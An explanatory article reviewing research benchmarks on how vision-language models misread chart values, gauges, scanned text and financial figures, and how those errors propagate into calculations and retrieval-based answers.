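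These scores are not success rates for ordinary charts, because the researchers tested candidate tasks on frontier models and kept only those that at least one model failed in a meaningful way. The same models score 80–90% on older chart benchmarks. The selection explains some of that gap, but the charts are also rarer, the ranges are often narrower and there is no partial credit. The results don't show how much each factor contributes.

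The 45.0% score has a margin of error of ±1.1 points. If all the tasks were equally hard, the margin for 2,000 attempts would be about 2.2 points. Assuming the reported margin describes the variation between repeated attempts, its smaller size implies that GPT-5.6 Sol passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. Two attempts at the same task would disagree only about one time in eight. Many of the failures therefore seem systematic, although a model can also fail a task 20 times with 20 different wrong values. The margin applies only to these 100 tasks, and the score on a different 100 could easily differ by several points.

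### One wrong input in a correct calculation

Models often fail Chartography questions because they misread one value, which puts the result outside the accepted range even though they picked the right curve, formula and procedure. Garre and colleagues warn that such an error is easy to miss because most of the written reasoning is correct. Some models made the error worse by rounding each value they read before calculating, even when the question asked for precision.

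One task asked for the median height of a four-year-old girl, and the experts accepted 100 to 101 cm. One model followed the correct curve but answered 101.5 cm, so it failed by half a centimetre. With a 5% tolerance, anything from about 96 to 106 cm would have passed. The paper gives the experts' own answer as 101.0 cm, while the launch post by Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, gives it as 100.5 cm, but the accepted range is the same in both.

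The benchmark's engineering example contains more than a misreading. A riprap apron is a bed of loose stone that protects the ground from erosion where water leaves a pipe. The task asks for the minimum width of the apron's downstream end, for a pipe 48 inches (4 feet) across carrying 73 cubic feet of water per second. An engineer would work it out like this:

1. Find the curve for a 48-inch pipe on the chart, which gives the apron's length for each flow.
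2. Notice that 73 is below the range of flows that the curve covers. Standard practice is then to use the curve's lowest value, which is 26 feet.
3. Add the pipe's diameter to get the width: 4 + 26 = 30 feet. The experts accepted 29 to 31.

One model extended the curve beyond its end and read a length of about 32 feet. It then used a made-up formula that adds three pipe diameters instead of one, and answered 3 × 4 + 32 = 44 feet.

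| Apron length used | Formula | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 26 feet | Correct | 30 feet |
| 32 feet | Correct | 36 feet |
| 26 feet | Invented | 38 feet |
| 32 feet | Invented | 44 feet |

Either mistake alone would have failed the task. The wrong length accounts for 6 of the 14 feet of error and the wrong formula for the other 8. With the correct formula, an error in the length carries over unchanged to the width, so a model has to get the length right to within a foot. Extrapolation alone doesn't explain the 32 feet, because the curve's lowest value is 26 feet and extending it to an even lower flow should have given less than that. The model presumably misread the chart as well as ignoring the convention.

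### Why more reasoning often doesn't help

Twelve models took the test at both a default and a higher reasoning setting. Eleven scored higher with more reasoning, by a median of 4.5 percentage points over all twelve, but the gains were uneven:

| Model | Default | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 29.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.6% | 24.4% |
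| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% | 16.7% |

Garre and colleagues found in the models' written reasoning that, when reasoning at greater length, the models often kept a wrong observation and reworked its consequences without looking at the chart again. In one task about a Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it, an error that more careful addition can't correct.

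This explanation fits some models better than others. GPT-5.4 more than doubled its score, so many of its errors at the default setting were probably ones that reasoning can fix, such as choosing the wrong convention or failing to complete a long calculation.

Tools made a much bigger difference than reasoning. Anthropic ran Chartography with and without them for the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic did so again for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. With tools, the models could crop the image and run code on it. All the scores are for the highest reasoning setting:

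| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

Cropping and code don't teach a model engineering conventions, such as what to do when a flow is off the end of a curve. The models must therefore have learned most of these conventions already, and failed without tools mainly because they couldn't read the images well enough. Anthropic also found that using tools could be much more cost-effective than extra reasoning alone. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from cropping and how much from code. In the ChartAgent experiments, cropping and other general tools barely helped GPT-4o on charts without printed values, so either code that measures the image matters a lot here or newer models use the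 same tools better.

Fable 5.1's score without tools was still slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 45.0%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements in its November models, so the best score without tools may have risen since. The 86.2% is more relevant in practice, because a professional would normally let the model use tools, but it still means that about one answer in seven is wrong.

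### Finding the step that failed

*PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) asks models for intermediate values, called checkpoints, as well as final answers, to separate misreadings from faulty calculations. A checkpoint might be the height of a peak. The benchmark has 450 engineering plots of 15 kinds. A program drew each plot from known parameters, so the correct values are exact. Each number the model returns has its own tolerance. A wrong final answer probably comes from misreading the plot if the checkpoint is also wrong, and from the later steps if the checkpoint is right.

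Ravishankara tested four models in January 2026, all of them now old:

| Model | Final answers correct | Checkpoints correct | Plots with every final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.7% | 78.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 68.3% | 32.4% |

GPT-4o scored 11 points higher on checkpoints than on final answers, which suggests that it often read the plot correctly and then failed to finish the derivation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher on checkpoints, but by only about a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored higher on final answers, which Ravishankara takes as a sign that fewer of their errors compounded.

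These averages are weak evidence about individual failures. The models returned the checkpoint and the final answer together and were not required to calculate one from the other. The tolerances also differ, and some plots have no checkpoints. Locating a fault in a plot requires comparing its checkpoint value and final answer.

All four models always found the resistance from a plot of current against voltage. The plot is a straight line, and the answer is the ratio of voltage to current at any point on it. Far from the origin, both readings are large, so a small misreading changes the ratio very little.

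No model got every final answer right on any plot of a bandpass filter, a circuit that lets through only a band of frequencies. The final answers include the frequency of the peak and the bandwidth, which is the distance between the two frequencies where the response is 3 decibels below the peak. Suppose these two frequencies are 950 and 1,050 Hz, so the bandwidth is 100 Hz. If a model reads the lower one 1% too low and the upper one 1% too high, it gets 940.5 and 1,060.5 Hz. The calculated bandwidth is then 120 Hz, which is 20% too high. If both readings are 1% too high, the calculated bandwidth is 101 Hz, a 1% error.

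Ravishankara attributes the failures to this kind of compounding, but compounding can't be the whole explanation. The models passed only 7–23% of the individual final answers on these plots, so they must often have missed the peak frequency too, which takes only a single reading.

### What grading by digits rewards

*MaterialFigBENCH* (Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) has 137 university-level materials science problems that require a figure. The researchers redrew the figures from textbooks and set ranges for values that have to be read by eye. For other numerical answers, an expert also judged whether the number of significant digits was appropriate.

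In one problem, the models had to find the maximum load on a metal cylinder 12.8 mm in diameter, using a graph of stress against strain. GPT-4o took the maximum stress to be 450 N/mm², multiplied it by an area of 128.7 mm² and typically answered 57,915 N. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 used similar intermediate values but gave answers with two significant digits, for example 58 kN. The expert marked 57,915 as correct, because it rounds properly to three significant digits, and 58 kN as wrong.

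The last digits of 57,915 have no physical meaning. They come from rounding the area to 128.7 before multiplying, and the unrounded area gives 57,906. Even if the 450 is exact, a diameter given as 12.8 mm could be anywhere from 12.75 to 12.85 mm, which puts the load between about 57,450 and 58,360 N. The answer the expert rejected, 58 kN, implies almost the same range, 57,500 to 58,500 N, while the accepted answer implies a precision of half a newton. If someone read the 450 off the curve and could be wrong by 5, that alone adds an uncertainty of about 640 N either way.

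Rounding can hide a small misreading, however, which is a reason to penalise answers with too few digits. With the correct area, any stress from about 447 to 454 gives a load that rounds to 58 kN. Yoshitake and colleagues suspect that newer models round to seem right more often. But an acceptable range for the load would catch large misreadings without a rule about digits.

The marking has no penalty for extra digits, but missing ones can turn a pass into a fail. Chartography also accepts any value inside the range, however many decimals it has, unless the answer breaks the question's terms. A developer who tunes a model on such scores has no reason to discourage false precision. *MaterialFigBENCH* also allows vague answers, because a model may answer with a range and the expert accepts it if it overlaps the correct one. If the correct range is 250–275, answers of 270–300 and 0–1,000 would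 both pass.

For another problem, the researchers carried the uncertainty of the reading through to the answer. The figure plots the logarithm of a diffusion coefficient, which describes how fast atoms of one metal spread through another, against the inverse of temperature. The points lie on a straight line. Its slope gives the activation energy, and its height where the inverse temperature is zero gives a constant called the pre-exponential factor. A person has to read two points, each of which is uncertain by about 0.1:

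| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm at 0.8 on the horizontal axis | −12.8 | −12.7 |
| Logarithm at 1.1 on the horizontal axis | −15.8 | −15.7 |
| Activation energy (kJ/mol) | 185.7 | 198.5 |
| Pre-exponential factor (m²/s) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The activation energy is known to within about 3% either way, but the highest possible pre-exponential factor is more than four times the lowest. Finding the factor means extending the line from 0.8 back to zero on the horizontal axis, so a slight tilt becomes a large difference in height, and undoing the logarithm turns that difference into a multiple. Although both values come from the same two readings, a 5% tolerance would be slightly generous for the energy and far too strict for the factor. GPT-4o solved the problem in 30% of its attempts, and o1 and GPT-5 in 62.5%.

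A correct answer doesn't always mean that the model read the figure. The researchers renamed carbon as "X" in iron-carbon diagrams, but the models often inferred what X was and used remembered values. ChatGPT solved one such problem without the figure. Every model failed a question about silicon, but all of them succeeded when the same image came with a question about germanium. When figures had slightly different values printed on them, the models used those values. The risk is greater when the values are not printed, because the model may use a remembered number that differs from the plotted curve and treat it like any other input.

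### Gauges

Gauges are visually simpler than most charts, and reading one takes little specialist knowledge. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MeasureBench, a benchmark of 1,272 real and 1,170 generated images of instruments such as pressure gauges, rulers and water meters. Annotators gave each real image a range of acceptable readings, such as 62 to 66 psi for a pressure gauge.

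The best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the correct unit on 96.2% of the real images but gave an acceptable value on only 30.7%. GPT-5 scored 96.0% on units and 19.9% on values. Most of the other models were also above 90% on units. The unit is often printed on the dial, and the type of instrument also suggests it, whereas the value depends on exactly where the needle points. A misreading such as "4.4 A" for an ammeter at 4.5 A is therefore easy to miss, because the quantity and unit are right and the number is plausible.

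Gemini 2.5 Pro read 80.2% of digital displays correctly, 31.5% of dials and 21.9% of linear scales. It read only 3.8% correctly on instruments that combine several displays, such as water meters with small dials for the decimals. A household's water bill depends on the difference between two meter readings. If the true readings are 728 and 740 cubic metres and a model reads the second as 750, the calculated consumption is 22 cubic metres instead of 12.

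Many readings were off by a single tick on the scale, but Lin and colleagues also found errors that averaging would not remove. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave far too many readings at multiples of ten, although the true values were spread fairly evenly. A larger model in the same family answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the divisions on a measuring cylinder but still reached the correct volume because a second mistake offset the first. On another cylinder, the same two mistakes might add to each other.

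As on Chartography, extra reasoning did little to improve scores. Six models read the images first without reasoning and then with up to 10,240 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of it, and their scores barely changed or fell. Detailed instructions for reading each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.6 points and GPT-5's by 0.1. These models date from 2025 and had no tools for enlarging or measuring the image.

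Newer models also did badly when the reading was changing. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 54 videos of a dial, a linear scale and a vernier scale, which has a second sliding scale for fine readings. A machine moved the instruments at set speeds, with a digital clock in the picture, and the models received five frames per second. A model passed if its readings had an average error of at most 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values. GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash failed in every configuration. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed only on the linear scale, in two settings.

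All four models read the clock almost perfectly, so their errors came from reading the scale. Some gave the same value throughout while the needle moved. Others repeated a value for several frames and then jumped, so their readings formed a staircase on the graph. Fu and colleagues think the models may work from a few snapshots instead of following the movement. In ten repeats of one test, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of about 14% and failed every time.

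A staircase is especially harmful when someone calculates a rate from the readings. Suppose a needle rises steadily by 5 units a second on a scale from 0 to 100. At five frames a second, the reading should go up by 1 each frame. If the model instead repeats a value for five frames and then jumps by 5, the calculated rate is zero four times and then 25 units a second. The readings are off by only 2 units on average and follow the true values closely, so over a long enough rise they would pass both of the study's thresholds. But an alarm set to go off at 10 units a second would sound falsely once every second.

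## Scanned text passed to search and question answering

In July 2013, a Xerox office scanner changed the room sizes on a building plan. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist David Kriesel described a copy on which one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as only 14. According to The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* (2013), the original labels were 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, so the scanner had probably repeated the 14.13 label on the wrong room.

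Kriesel had switched OCR off, so the fault was in the picture itself and not in any attempt to read it. The machines saved their scans in JBIG2, an image format for scanned text. Software that compresses a page into this format typically works as follows:

1. It cuts the page into small patches, such as single characters.
2. It groups the patches that look alike.
3. It stores one patch from each group, with a list of the places where the others stood.
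4. When someone opens the file, the viewer pastes the stored patch into all of those places.

Storing one image for each group of similar characters saves space because a page repeats the same characters many times. But if the matching is too loose, a small 6 can be grouped with the 8s and replaced by an 8. The lossless version also stores the difference between each original character image and its substitute, which restores the 6. Xerox's software seems to have left out this correction.

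The wrong digits looked right because each was a real character from the same page. A bad scan usually blurs digits, which prompts readers to check them, but these were sharp. People noticed the errors only when a number was inconsistent with something else on the page. On the plan, the larger room was labelled with the smaller area. In a cost table, someone noticed that 65 had become 85 because such tables usually list costs in ascending order. Few numbers can be checked against others nearby in this way, and the bug had been in the machines for eight years.

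Scanning the page again would not always have revealed the errors. The WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong numbers in each of three runs, so comparing two scans would have exposed the problem. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same substitutions every time, a systematic error that a second scan would have repeated.

Xerox at first recommended its factory settings as safe. Kriesel then reproduced the fault with the recommended compression and a higher resolution, and on 12 August the company confirmed a bug that affected every compression setting. According to a correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*, Xerox said the problem affected scanning but not photocopying. The company's patch removed pattern matching from the software, but hundreds of thousands of machines needed the patch, and it couldn't repair existing files.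 If a scan changed 65 to 85, a model that reads the file perfectly still gets a value 31% too high, and the file contains no trace of the original number. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for IT security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

### Models that correct what they read

Vision-language models can also produce text that reads well but is wrong, because they have learned which words usually appear together. This helps them read smudged print, but it can lead them to replace an unusual word with a likely one, for example by transcribing the typo "prbolem" as "problem".

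Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured this with 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took text from the web, altered about 5% of the characters and produced legible pages. Some versions had shuffled letters inside words, and others had letters swapped for similar-looking or random ones. A faithful transcription keeps these errors. They tested eight general vision-language models, five models specialised in OCR and two traditional OCR programs, which use almost no knowledge of language.

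Their main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of words that a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct text. These are some of the results for English pages with shuffled letters:

| System | Rise in word error rate (points) | Words misread on clean pages | Unaltered words misread on altered pages | Share of errors on altered words that restored the original |
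|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 0.13 | 0.35% | 0.41% | 0% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.17 | 0.40% | 0.57% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (general) | 1.94 | 0.73% | 2.45% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 3.31 | 0.40% | 2.93% | 31% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised) | 3.42 | 0.42% | 3.76% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-4B (general) | 6.90 | 1.34% | 7.89% | 46% |

The last column is a share of errors, not of all altered words. olmOCR misread about 5% of the shuffled words, so it restored the original spelling of roughly one in 35. Most of the additional errors were in words that nobody had altered (about nine-tenths for Qwen3-VL-4B), so a few typos can make a whole page less reliable. Lee and colleagues suspect that the restorations and the errors elsewhere share a mechanism, because models that restore more words also tend to make more errors in the rest of the page.

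Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, avoided this almost completely in English, but its word error rate rose by up to 2.1 points in Korean. Traditional OCR isn't always a safe choice either, since Tesseract got about 40% of Korean words wrong even on clean pages.

The researchers also highlighted an altered word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model gave the original word instead of the altered one in 4.9% of cases when they had shuffled the letters and in 6.0% when they had used similar-looking ones, but never when the letters were random. It restored short words most often and never restored shuffled words of eight or more letters. Sometimes it answered with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "keto" instead of an altered "health" in an audiobook listing about the keto diet. The result resembles the Xerox fault but has a different cause.

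Instructing two of the models not to correct anything reduced the rise in errors by roughly 30–50%, but they then made slightly more errors on clean pages.

Lee and colleagues altered only words made up entirely of letters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to numbers. An invoice number is much like a random string, with no familiar word for the model to restore. But models are biased towards certain values for some numbers, as with the model that read most real clocks as 10:10. A model might "correct" a number to such a value as easily as it corrects a misspelt word.

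The closest evidence on numbers comes from a test with 150 real documents containing product codes, each a random string of ten letters and digits. Five small vision-language models extracted the codes directly from the images, with a median score of 68.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong codes. When OCR read the documents first and a language model then found the codes in the text, the median was 93.5. Some of this gap may not be due to reading, because the model that searched the OCR text was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much stronger than the small models that had to both read the documents and find the codes.

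### A low error rate and one wrong digit

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate, which counts every character equally. It is the smallest number of single-character replacements, deletions and insertions that would turn the output into the correct text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text.

Suppose a system reads an invoice of 2,000 characters and makes one mistake, reading $1,250 as $7,250. Its character error rate is only 0.05%, but the amount is nearly six times the correct value. Another system that leaves out twenty full stops but reads the amount correctly has an error rate of 1%, twenty times higher.

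*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). Most of the documents are typewritten, and the microfilm scans are very noisy. Qwen 3.6, an open general-purpose model, had the lowest median character error rate (CER), at 1.72% with reasoning switched on. Its mean was 11.17% because a few pages had very high error rates. Models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same text over and over, often at long rows of dots.

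The traditional program docTR had a slightly better mean than Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, at 10.23%, but a much worse median, at 5.74%. Gardella and colleagues conclude that vision-language models consistently outperform traditional OCR, but whether that holds depends on how much weight one gives to occasional severe failures.

Even a 1.72% error rate is high for text that contains important numbers. If errors fell on characters at random, a seven-digit number would be read correctly 89% of the time, and ten such numbers would all be read correctly only 30% of the time. The true figures could be better or worse, because the error rate doesn't show how many of the wrong characters are digits.

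Gardella and colleagues also found errors that barely affect the rate but change what a document means. Models added names to lists of people, and replaced people and countries with others, usually where the text was clearly legible. They also corrected some spelling mistakes but not others, so a later program couldn't reliably undo the corrections. The researchers give examples of these errors but no counts, so it is unclear how common they are.

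Although the prompt included an instruction to mark unreadable text as illegible, most of the models shown in the paper's example produced plausible but invented words when a region contained no recoverable text. These words differed between models, which suggests that comparing transcriptions could reveal some of them.

### Leaving out unreadable characters

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a benchmark called KIE-HVQA to test whether models admit that they can't read something. It has 400 test items based on identity cards, receipts and other documents, in which the researchers blurred or covered some of the characters. A model should copy the clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for those that nobody could. The scores measure how similar the output is to the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match:

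| Model | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| The researchers' 7-billion-parameter model | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

These models are all old now, and their scores for clear characters are suspiciously low. GPT-4o can read clear print, as its results on charts with printed values show. Its score of 22.8 here probably has more to do with the unusual task of sorting characters by legibility than with its ability to read them. The researchers trained their own model on this task, which likely explains part of its lead.

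In that training, fine-tuning on worked examples brought the average to 52.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 58.1. The reinforcement learning reward combined the scores for clear characters, damaged characters and the final answer. When He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters, the score on damaged ones was 44.2, compared with 61.3 under the combined reward. The model's results on ordinary text-reading tests hardly changed, so learning to leave gaps didn't make it noticeably worse at reading intact text.

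Leaving a gap for an unreadable digit helps only if the next program detects the gap. If the 7 in 1274 is unreadable, the correct output on this benchmark is "12 4". Because some countries use spaces to separate thousands, many programs remove them before converting text to a number, and would then calculate with 124. A question mark in place of the missing digit would be safer, since converting "12?4" to a number would normally fail.

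### What OCR errors do to search and answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to a question. A language model then writes an answer based on those passages. OCR errors can therefore keep the retriever from finding the right passage, and they can also give the model a wrong value to work with.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure both effects systematically. Its benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions and 8,561 pages from seven fields, including law, finance and newspapers. GPT-4o generated the questions from corrected text, and the researchers filtered and checked them.

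The researchers distorted the page images in eight ways, including blur, shadows, creases and specks, to vary the number of OCR errors. They made one version with a weak distortion on each page, one with a strong distortion, and one with two distortions chosen at random. Three OCR systems read all three versions. The researchers measured the damage as the share of questions whose supporting passage no longer closely matched the original text.

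When this share exceeded 60%, performance fell by nearly half for most of the retrievers and language models. Keyword search and a retriever that compares meanings both got worse. Performance fell more on questions about tables, formulas and charts than on questions about plain text. Stray formatting commands and inconsistent table formats did less harm, lowering performance by at most 12.7% in retrieval and 9.1% in answering, even on questions about tables, formulas and charts.

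Zhang and colleagues also ran six OCR systems on the pages without added distortions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, gave the best results overall. The scores below measure the overlap between the generated and correct answers, out of 100:

| Questions | Corrected text | Text from Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.1 | 31.1 | 14% |
| About plain text | 45.0 | 40.6 | 10% |
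| About tables | 34.6 | 31.1 | 10% |
| About charts | 32.9 | 19.0 | 42% |
| In financial documents | 27.2 | 22.9 | 16% |

The scores are low even with corrected text because the researchers used small, now outdated language models and gave them only two passages per question. The relative losses are more informative than the scores themselves, though a stronger model might correct for more of the errors. About 35% of the correct answers are numbers, but Zhang and colleagues don't score these separately. Benchmarks of financial figures test numbers more directly, and in financial documents a program can often check the values against a printed total.

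The answer can also be wrong when the OCR system reads the text correctly. One of the questions asks for a P value (a measure of statistical evidence) that a medical paper gives as 0.000003. In one run, the OCR text was correct, but the retriever returned a different page of the paper. The language model took a P value from that page and answered 0.000000002, which is 1,500 times smaller. Both are plausible P values, so a reader would be unlikely to notice the error.

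### Recognition scores and answer accuracy

More accurate OCR text doesn't always give better search results. In OHRBench, the OCR system MinerU produced text with fewer errors than Marker did, but the retrievers found more of the relevant evidence in Marker's text.

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, examined this mismatch with InduOCRBench. It contains 570 documents, most of them from business use and chosen to cover 11 difficult types. The researchers ran ten OCR systems on them and passed all the text through the same retriever. GPT-5 then answered the questions, and another language model graded the answers. These are the averages for nine of the types:

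| Document type | Recognition score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Meaning in the formatting | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Very high resolution | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

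Document types with better recognition mostly had better answers too. In eight of the nine types, the share of correct answers was higher than the recognition score, probably because GPT-5 could often answer correctly despite garbled text. The exception was documents in which formatting carries meaning, such as crossed-out or coloured text.

That exception is partly due to how the questions were written. GPT-5 wrote most of the other questions, but people wrote the ones for this type and asked specifically about formatting such as underlined words and red notes. OCR systems often discard such formatting, so the low score mainly reflects questions about information that was no longer in the text. Ordinary questions about these documents may fail less often.

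Formatting can matter a great deal for a calculation, however. In one example contract, someone had crossed out the 90-day delivery deadline and the $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The OCR output had every character right but lost the crossing-out, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model wrongly attributed the confusion to drafting errors, but its answer still alerted the reader to a problem. A program that took the first number in each pair would have given no warning. For a delivery after 75 days, it would have calculated no penalty, when the supplier owed $30,000.

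Tables were a bigger problem than running text. HunyuanOCR, a specialised model, scored 95.8 for text and 91.8 for tables on an older benchmark, but 86.1 for text and 52.5 for tables on InduOCRBench. For tables that continue on another page, the share of correct answers ranged from 25.7% to 74.6%, depending on the OCR system.

With text from PaddleOCR-VL, which had the highest recognition score, the share of evidence the retriever found for these tables was 11 percentage points lower than with perfect text, and answer accuracy was 22 points lower. The model therefore gave some wrong answers even when the retriever found the right passage, possibly because the second half of a table can arrive without its column headings. The model then has the right digits but can't tell which year or product they belong to. Sun and colleagues don't report results for numerical answers separately. They also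 report 100% accuracy for perfect text in one comparison and 89.8% in another, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain.

Giving GPT-5 the images of the retrieved pages instead of their OCR text lowered its average accuracy from 73.5% to 52.9%. Accuracy rose only for documents with meaningful formatting, from 40.3% to 51.6%, because crossed-out text and colours are still visible in the image. Newer models that can enlarge parts of a page may do better, as they do on charts. A system could also search the text and then check the numbers against the image before calculating, although this wouldn't help if the scanned image itself is wrong.

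## Financial documents whose figures are then calculated with

An offering document for asset-backed certificates lists principal amounts of $500,000,000 for Class A and $21,429,000 for Class B. When GPT-4o transcribed the page, it wrote $21,829,000 for Class B. *FINCRITICALED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an example of a transcription that looks right but is factually unreliable. The model also changed the row label "Certificate rate" to "Interest rate", probably because the next row was "Interest paid".

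How much the wrong digit matters depends on the calculation. The earlier issue in the last row is invented:

| Quantity | Correct | With the misread digit | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class B amount | $21,429,000 | $21,829,000 | 1.9% |
| Total of both classes | $521,429,000 | $521,829,000 | 0.08% |
| Increase over an earlier Class B issue of $21,000,000 | $429,000 | $829,000 | 93% |

The error is $400,000 in every row, as the propagation formula implies for simple sums and differences. It is very small relative to the total but nearly doubles the increase. If the earlier issue had been $21,600,000, the error would have turned a fall of $171,000 into a rise of $229,000. The misread amount would have been within the 5% tolerance that benchmarks usually allow for charts.

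### Accuracy measured fact by fact

FinCriticalED, the benchmark that includes this page, has 859 pages, mostly from financial contracts and filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Four annotators marked 9,481 facts on them: numbers, dates and periods, monetary units, names of companies and other entities, and financial concepts such as "net income". A system transcribes each page, and GPT-4o judges whether the transcription preserves each fact in its proper context. Code overrides GPT-4o's judgment when the text matches exactly. Financial fact accuracy is the share of facts preserved. Accountants write negative numbers in brackets, so a system that transcribes "(1,200)" as "1,200" gets that fact wrong.

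Here are some of the results for 13 systems, with a common measure of word overlap (ROUGE-1) for comparison:

| System | Word overlap | Numbers | Monetary units | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| MinerU2.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 54.1% | 94.6% |
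| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.1% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 66.8% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 59.6% | 81.9% | 71.7% |

Qwen3.5 had slightly more word overlap than Llama 4 Maverick, but the share of facts it preserved was 7 percentage points lower. MinerU2.5 had the best score for numbers and the worst for monetary units. If it loses the words "in thousands", the amount can be a thousand times too small even when every digit is correct.

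He, Qian and colleagues conclude that numbers and monetary units are the facts most prone to error. That is true of the weaker systems, but the four best general-purpose models all made more mistakes with names than with numbers. The researchers used clean images rendered from web pages, not scanned paper, so error rates on real scans are probably higher.

The low GPT scores are partly due to missing text. GPT-5 left out 24% of the numbers and GPT-4o 31%, often because the transcription stopped early. If missing numbers count as wrong, as the definition implies, GPT-5 correctly transcribed about 88% of the numbers it included and GPT-4o about 87%. If a program that uses the transcription treats a missing Class B amount as zero, the total for the two classes of certificates will be 4% too low, without any warning.

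Financial experts also reviewed 306 transcriptions from six of the systems. Llama 4 Maverick got at least one critical fact wrong on 15.7% of its pages. If its errors were independent, 96.9% accuracy with 11 facts per page would have led to errors on about 29% of pages, so they probably cluster on difficult pages. Pages that mix tables and text were the hardest for most systems.

### Reading errors and calculation errors

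FinCriticalED measures only transcription. *FinMMDocR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) tested both reading and calculation with 1,200 questions about financial documents that average 51 pages. A typical question requires about five values and six calculation steps, and two-thirds of the questions need evidence from more than one page. The models wrote programs to do the calculations, and an answer had to be within 0.2% of the correct one. The $521,829,000 total would fall within even this strict tolerance.

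The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, answered 58.0% of the questions correctly from page images. The researchers then examined 100 of its failures, many of which had more than one cause:

| Type of error | Failures that included it |
|---|---|
| Failing to find or correctly extract information from the document | 78 |
| Wrong formula or invalid reasoning | 44 |
| Misunderstanding the task or its assumptions | 33 |
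| Arithmetic, including rounding | 5 |

Arithmetic errors were rare because code did the arithmetic. The 78 document errors include correctly read numbers taken from the wrong page or table, as well as misread digits. Every value has to be right, so even a small error rate per value could explain a low score.

Tang, E and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped from 63.9% on questions with up to four extraction steps to 51.5% on those with more. They attribute most of the decline to extraction, but accuracy fell by almost the same amount when they grouped the questions by calculation steps. Questions with more values to find usually need more calculation too, so the sample of failures is better evidence of what causes the errors.

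Sorting failures by hand takes a lot of work. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the two kinds of error automatically by asking for two numbers. It uses company filings in XBRL, a format in which machine-readable tags identify each figure and specify which figures add up to which. In one of its three tasks, a model must return both the value the company reported and the value it should have reported according to the filing's own calculation rules.

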